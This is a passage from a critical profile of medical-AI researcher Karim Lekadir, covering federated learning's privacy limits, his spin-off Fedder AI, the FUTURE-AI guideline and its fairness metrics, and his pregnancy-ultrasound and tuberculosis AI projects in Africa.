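Federated learning removes the most obvious privacy risk by keeping scans in the hospital, but the parameters that leave the hospital depend on those scans and can carry traces of them. Cristian Izquierdo, the scientific lead of DataTools4Heart at the University of Barcelona, therefore overstated the protection when he told the European Society of Cardiology (2025) that federated learning allows collaboration "without compromising privacy". An attacker who sees a hospital's updates may be able to reconstruct parts of an image. An attacker who has only the finished model may be able to work out whether a particular person's scan was in the training data, which would reveal a diagnosis if all the patients in that data had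 cancer.

Two techniques give partial protection. DataTools4Heart added secure multi-party computation, which combines the hospitals' parameters without revealing any single hospital's contribution. It doesn't remove what the finished model may have memorised. Differential privacy addresses that by limiting how much any one patient can affect the training and adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) combined it with federated segmentation in *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation*.

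### AIFIX and Fedder AI

Lekadir is now trying to turn federated learning into a product. His AIFIX project, which began in 2025, is developing a platform that can work with slow internet connections and computers of unequal power. The project is due to test it on pregnancy scans from Europe, Africa and Asia. His CV lists AIFIX as an ERC Consolidator Grant, but CORDIS lists it as a Proof of Concept grant, the ERC's smaller scheme for putting results to use, which is consistent with the sum of €150,000. His Consolidator Grant is AIMIX, worth €2.2 million.

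The AIFIX plan includes a business model, with licences, subscriptions and "data monetisation" among the possible sources of income. Lekadir has also co-founded a company, Fedder AI, which offers a platform for training AI on hospital data without moving the data. The Bosch i Gimpera Foundation's *The University of Barcelona creates a spin-off that uses artificial intelligence* names three colleagues in the company's management: Carlos Martín-Isla for technology, Kaisar Kushibar for science, and the sociologist Laura Arbelaez for ethics and regulation. ICREA is also part of the company. AIFIX and Fedder AI are developing much the same thing, though neither CORDIS nor the foundation links them.

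Lekadir therefore has a commercial interest in federated learning, which he also studies with public money and recommends to hospitals. Martín-Isla and Kushibar, who co-wrote the federated nnU-Net paper, have the same interest. This is normal for a university spin-off and no reason to reject their results. The laboratory has published the code for federated nnU-Net so others can check it, but comparisons by groups with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence. The foundation doesn't disclose how the founders divided the shares.

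### Colleagues and present roles

Several of the laboratory's senior members began as Lekadir's doctoral students. Campello finished in 2023 with a thesis on heart images from multiple centres, Martín-Isla and Izquierdo finished in 2024, and Lidia Garrucho, first author on the MAMA-MIA paper, finished in 2025. The CV lists eight current students, including Grzegorz Skorupko. Kushibar is an assistant professor, and Oliver Díaz, an associate professor, worked on both the MAMA-MIA and federated nnU-Net papers. Polyxeni Gkontra has spoken publicly for DataTools4Heart and co-wrote a 2026 review with Lekadir on AI for heart failure.

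Steffen Petersen, a cardiologist at Queen Mary University of London, is one of his most regular collaborators outside Barcelona. Petersen was an investigator in euCanSHare and wanted to use its data for research on preventing heart failure in people with diabetes. The two were still publishing together in 2026, including on the risks of AI in heart imaging.

Lekadir has also joined the university's Institute of Neurosciences, UBneuro, as head of its AI for Mental Health group. Since EarlyCause, he has led the university's part in three more European projects on mental health, two about young people and one about depression in pregnancy.

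As of late 2026, he also sits on EIBIR's scientific advisory board and the European Society of Cardiology's committee on digital cardiology and AI. His term on the executive board of the MICCAI Society runs from 2021 to 2026.

Others lead two of his newest projects, in which he is a partner. One of these, COMPASS-AI, began in October 2025 and aims to work out how hospitals can introduce AI safely, especially in cancer care and remote regions. It will test its advice in four pilot studies. The EU is paying €4.05 million. His CV gives €5.06 million, which appears to be the whole budget, with the EU covering 80%.

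AIM-SAFE is a project on medication errors that a research group in Geneva initiated, according to DS4DH's *AIM-SAFE* (2026). A Danish hospital, Sønderjylland, coordinates it. The partners plan an AI assistant that will run on the hospitals' own computers and warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, especially in older patients and people with cancer. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *SDU researchers behind new EU project on artificial intelligence and medication safety* (2026), they intend to test it on data from 40,000 to 50,000 patients at six hospitals. The University of Barcelona's share is €666,250 out of €16.7 million, or 4%.

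## What does he argue about AI in medicine, and how has he acted on it?

Lekadir's two main public arguments are that medical AI should meet explicit requirements before doctors use it on patients, and that AI built only for rich countries will widen the health gap between rich and poor. He has acted on the first mainly through the FUTURE-AI guideline, and on the second through a series of projects in Africa.

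### The risks he stresses

Lekadir co-wrote a study on AI in healthcare for the European Parliament's Panel on the Future of Science and Technology. Shortly before he was due to present it in February 2022, he described five risks in an interview with the European Science-Media Hub, titled *Prof. Karim Lekadir*.

He put clinical safety first, warning that a program can harm patients if its data are poor, the patients at a new hospital are different, or the staff lack training. He also warned about programs that are less accurate for Black patients than for white ones, about cyberattacks, and about doctors and patients rejecting even a good system because they don't understand or trust it. He asked "who is responsible for the error?" and said the answer was unclear. He therefore wanted continuous information on how developers design and test each tool and how doctors use it.

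These are risks from ordinary medical software. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about risks from advanced AI in general, such as losing control of it. When the interviewer asked about human-like robots, he said that AI would speed up some work but "will not fully replace humans in the near future".

Distrust is an odd item on this list because it can protect patients from tools that nobody has shown to work, though patients lose out when doctors refuse to use a tool that does. Lekadir generally treats low adoption as a problem to solve, as does FUTURE-AI, which aims both to make medical AI safer and to get more of it into hospitals.

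### From 16 authors to 117 experts

FUTURE-AI began as a paper on medical imaging with 16 authors. The paper, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021), drew on five European projects, including EuCanImage, and proposed 55 checklist points. Two of the co-authors, Luis Martí-Bonmatí of La Fe hospital in Valencia and Kostas Marias of the Foundation for Research and Technology in Greece, also worked on the later guideline.

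The paper gave examples of what can go wrong. In one study, researchers trained a program to segment the heart, using scans of about as many women as men, but 80% of the people were white. The program was equally accurate for men and women, but its average accuracy was 93% for white people and 83% for Chinese people.

The name is an acronym of six principles, which Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, the guideline in The BMJ, turned into recommendations:

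| Principle | What a medical AI tool should do | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Work equally well for different groups of people | 3 |
| Universality | Work outside the place where it was built | 4 |
| Traceability | Come with records and monitoring, from development to daily use | 6 |
| Usability | Help its users reach a clinical goal safely and efficiently | 5 |
| Robustness | Stay accurate when the input data vary | 3 |
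| Explainability | Give clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its results | 2 |

Seven general recommendations, on matters such as privacy and regulation, bring the total to 30. Lekadir and colleagues "highly recommend" 26 of the 30 for tools meant for patients, but only 13 for research prototypes.

The principles don't apply equally to every tool. For example, in *FUTURE-AI*, a 2023 preprint of the guideline, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues wrote that segmentation may need no explanation but that an explanation is critical for diagnosis. This makes sense because a doctor can see whether an outline follows the edge of the heart but can't check a diagnosis just by looking at it.

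### How the experts reached agreement

The consortium used a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote over several rounds and the organisers revise the text in between. It took two years:

1. Six groups of three experts, one group for each principle, drafted 55 recommendations.
2. The consortium grew to 72 members, who rated the drafts in an online survey. The organisers merged some and dropped others, which left 22 and a list of 16 disputed points.
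3. The members widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare, and the list grew to 30.
4. They refined the wording and rated each recommendation separately for prototypes and for tools meant for patients.
5. Lekadir and Martijn Starmans, of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, drafted the paper as its first and last authors, and the other members commented on it.
6. Another 44 experts, who had not taken part until then, gave written feedback and voted.
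7. Four online meetings in June 2023 settled the remaining disputes.
8. In the final vote, the consortium had 117 members from 50 countries, and fewer than 5% of them disagreed with any recommendation.

So many experts from so many fields and countries are unlikely to have overlooked a major type of risk. But the 5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the voters were members of the consortium. Only some of the 44 outside experts had joined it, so people who disliked the project were probably less likely to vote. Earlier rounds had also removed much of what members objected to, especially recommendations that named specific methods.

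Members dropped a proposal to have third parties carry out the clinical evaluations because they judged it impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. They may have been right, but third-party evaluation would have been one of the strongest checks on developers, who have an interest in good results. Without it, a company can follow the guideline and still run the clinical evaluation of its own product.

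### Following one recommendation through an example

The third fairness recommendation is to measure bias and, where necessary, correct it. Suppose a developer has a program that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays and tests it on 1,000 people from each of two regions, A and B. In A, 200 of the people tested have the disease, and in B, 50 do. In both regions, the program flags 90% of the people with tuberculosis and wrongly flags 10% of the people without it.

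| | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 260 (26%) |
| Region B | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 140 (14%) |

One measure that Lekadir and colleagues suggest is statistical parity, which compares how often the program flags people in each group:

difference = P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B) = 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12

They give −0.1 to 0.1 as an example of an acceptable range, so the program fails. Another measure they suggest, equalised odds, compares the groups' error rates among sick people and among healthy people. These rates are the same in A and B, so the program passes.

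Equalised odds is the better choice here, because tuberculosis really is more common in A. To pass the parity test, the program would have to miss more sick people in A or flag more people in B, most of whom are healthy. But the guideline doesn't settle which measure to use, so a developer could choose whichever makes the product look better.

The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* similarly criticizes the treatment of fairness in FUTURE-AI and two other guidelines for its "minimal specificity". Lekadir and colleagues deliberately left out specific techniques because the right one depends on the disease, the data and the users. That is a good reason not to impose one measure on everyone, but they could still have said when each measure is appropriate.

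If the developer finds a bias, correcting it may make the program less accurate overall. The recommendation is therefore to test how any correction affects both fairness and accuracy, and to tell users about whatever bias remains.

### Does following the guideline improve care?

The experts agree on the guideline, but nobody appears to have tested whether patients do better when developers follow it. Researchers would have to compare tools built according to the guideline with similar tools that weren't.

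Earlier research rarely met the standard, according to the best data so far. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) scored 325 studies against the 30 recommendations. The studies averaged 5.1 out of 30, with 37% of the available points for fairness but only 1% for traceability.

All these studies came out before The BMJ published the guideline, so the scores don't show whether people now follow it. They also make the research look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the recommendations matter mainly for tools in clinical use. An early experiment, for example, has little need for a system that logs how doctors use it. Starmans is the last author of this review too, so it isn't an independent assessment of the guideline.

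The review showed that the recommendations are open to interpretation. When three reviewers scored the same papers separately, their agreement on FUTURE-AI was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they discussed what the items meant, it rose to 0.92. A team can therefore apply the guideline consistently, but teams working separately may still interpret it differently.

Other researchers already use FUTURE-AI to assess medical AI. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of large general-purpose imaging models, records which of the six principles each study covers. A study counts as covering a principle if it describes even one relevant design choice or test, regardless of quality. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls the guideline an excellent source for extending the assessment of new health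 technology. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that public summaries of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration include a section on trustworthy AI, which could follow the six principles.

This is evidence of influence among researchers, not of better tools in hospitals. Compliance is also easy to claim. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (2025) presents a "passport" that documents how developers built and tested an AI product, and says the passport reflects all six principles. For universality, it cites an export function that lets users choose how much detail they want. In the guideline, universality means that a tool works for new patients and in new clinics, which an export function does nothing to ensure.

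Kunal Khashu, of the American hospital company HCA Healthcare, raises a different objection in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (2026). He credits FUTURE-AI with more practical guidance than the World Health Organization's principles, but argues that it does not define how a hospital should govern AI or who has the right to decide what. This is largely fair. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that hospitals assign responsibility for audits, maintenance and errors, but they acknowledge that the field has not settled who should carry out the audits or answer for the errors. Lekadir had already raised the question of who should answer for errors in 2022. Khashu proposes an alternative framework, but it is conceptual and just as untested.

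Lekadir and colleagues also concede that following the guideline may be expensive, and that the cost could widen disparities by burdening small developers and poor health systems most. They answer that planning for the requirements from the start can cost less than rebuilding a finished tool. Even if that is true, a rural clinic may be unable to afford either. Lekadir's two arguments therefore conflict to some extent, because every requirement that makes AI safer can also make it harder for poor countries to build or buy.

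### Why he went to Africa

Most medical AI is trained on data from patients in rich countries and runs on those countries' hospital equipment. A program may do worse on a cheap ultrasound machine in a village, or fail to run without a fast internet connection. If only rich hospitals benefit, the gap between them and poor hospitals grows even though nobody's care has become worse.

In a 2024 interview, Lekadir told MICCAI that Africa had plenty of talent but lacked local data, computing resources and access to opportunities. He called cooperation "a two-way stream" and said researchers from elsewhere should also visit African institutions, so that innovations are "not limited to high-income countries". He discussed the topic again in 2025, in a talk at the European Congress of Radiology and in an episode on health equity of the podcast AI-ready Healthcare, *Karim Lekadir* (2025).

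A program that works less well in rural Kenya than in Barcelona may still be worth using in Kenya, because where there is no specialist, it may be better than what patients have now. The guideline allows for this, since its test of clinical usefulness is a comparison with the current standard of care.

### The AFRICAI network and MICCAI in Marrakesh

Lekadir was general chair of MICCAI 2024 with Julia Schnabel of Helmholtz Munich. The conference took place in Marrakesh from 6 to 10 October 2024 and was the first MICCAI held in Africa.

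In MICCAI Daily's *MICCAI 2024 Preview* (2022), Lekadir said that the organisers didn't want to "just go to Africa, have a conference, and come back". They had set up AFRICAI, a network for AI in biomedical imaging, which already had almost 500 members across the continent and held monthly online classes. A summer school followed in 2023. Lekadir and Schnabel (2023), in *MICCAI 2024*, also promised the conference's first keynote by a researcher based in Africa and pointed to Morocco's welcoming visa policy.

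According to Lekadir, 17 African countries were represented in Marrakesh, 183% more than the year before, which implies six that year. The count of countries doesn't show how many African researchers came, and he gave no total for attendance. Holding the conference in Africa would also have raised the number by itself, so later conferences on other continents are a better test of whether the network has had a lasting effect.

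### AIMIX: pregnancy scans by midwives

Lekadir's main attempt to build AI for a low-resource setting is AIMIX, which his ERC Consolidator Grant funds. In much of rural Africa, few people know how to perform an ultrasound scan, so problems in pregnancy can go unnoticed. Scanning is difficult partly because it takes manual skill. A trained sonographer watches the screen while tilting the probe until the right cross-section of the baby appears.

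AIMIX has developed a protocol for "blind sweeps", in which a midwife or nurse moves the probe across the woman's belly along set paths, without having to look for a particular view. Software can then search the recorded images for the useful ones.

By the end of June 2025, the project had recruited more than 1,349 pregnant women in Kenya and collected over 2,400 standard scans and 1,900 blind sweeps, according to CORDIS's *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Accessible Medical Imaging Across Resource-Limited Settings*. The project had also set up federated learning across five African countries and Spain.

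The project also followed one of FUTURE-AI's general recommendations by involving the people a tool will affect. The team held more than 47 community meetings and studied the ethical and cultural concerns of 84 participants. ICREA's *Trustworthy AI in healthcare* describes a meeting with women in rural Kilifi, in south-east Kenya, about their hopes and worries. The team learned that local religious leaders could help win acceptance for the tools, and involved these leaders in design and promotion. This probably makes women more likely to agree to a scan, but the software still has to interpret the scan correctly.

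The dataset is a solid result, since comparable scans from sub-Saharan Africa are scarce. The evidence for the tools is much weaker. According to the project's report on CORDIS, workers with little ultrasound experience can get diagnostic-quality scans, and federated learning considerably improved the models' performance across sites, but the report gives no accuracy figures for either claim. It also doesn't report any effect on the health of mothers or babies. To measure that, the team would have to compare clinics that use the tools with clinics that don't, and count the complications each group detects and treats.

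### Plans for tuberculosis and for offline assistants

AFRICAI-RI, a newer project that runs from 2025 to 2029, is still mostly a plan. It is meant to connect hospitals, universities and research centres so that they can develop AI for lung diseases such as tuberculosis and pneumonia without pooling patients' data. Lekadir coordinates it with Dinis Nguenha of the Manhiça Health Research Centre in Mozambique. Ten of its 14 institutions are in Africa, each in a different country.

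In a University of Barcelona statement (2026), Lekadir called the project a step towards "data sovereignty" and said the aim was to build "with Africa and for Africa". Nguenha spoke of a future in which "Africa drives the standards for ethical and scalable digital health". Keeping scans in African hospitals supports data sovereignty, but it also depends on who owns the finished models and who earns money from them, which the statement doesn't cover.

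GenAIMIX builds on AIMIX with a €150,000 ERC Proof of Concept grant from 2026. It will develop conversational assistants that guide midwives and nurses as they perform pregnancy scans. According to AlphaGalileo's *A UB project will develop generative AI assistants for resource-limited hospitals*, current assistants need too much computing power, depend on the cloud and can't work in local languages. GenAIMIX's assistants should run offline on low-power devices.

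The team plans to try the assistants in three rural maternity clinics in Kenya and measure how they affect the way midwives and nurses take and use scans. This would begin to fill the gap in the AIMIX results. Three clinics are probably too few to show whether the assistants prevent deaths or serious complications, because these are uncommon and a reliable comparison needs a very large number of pregnancies.
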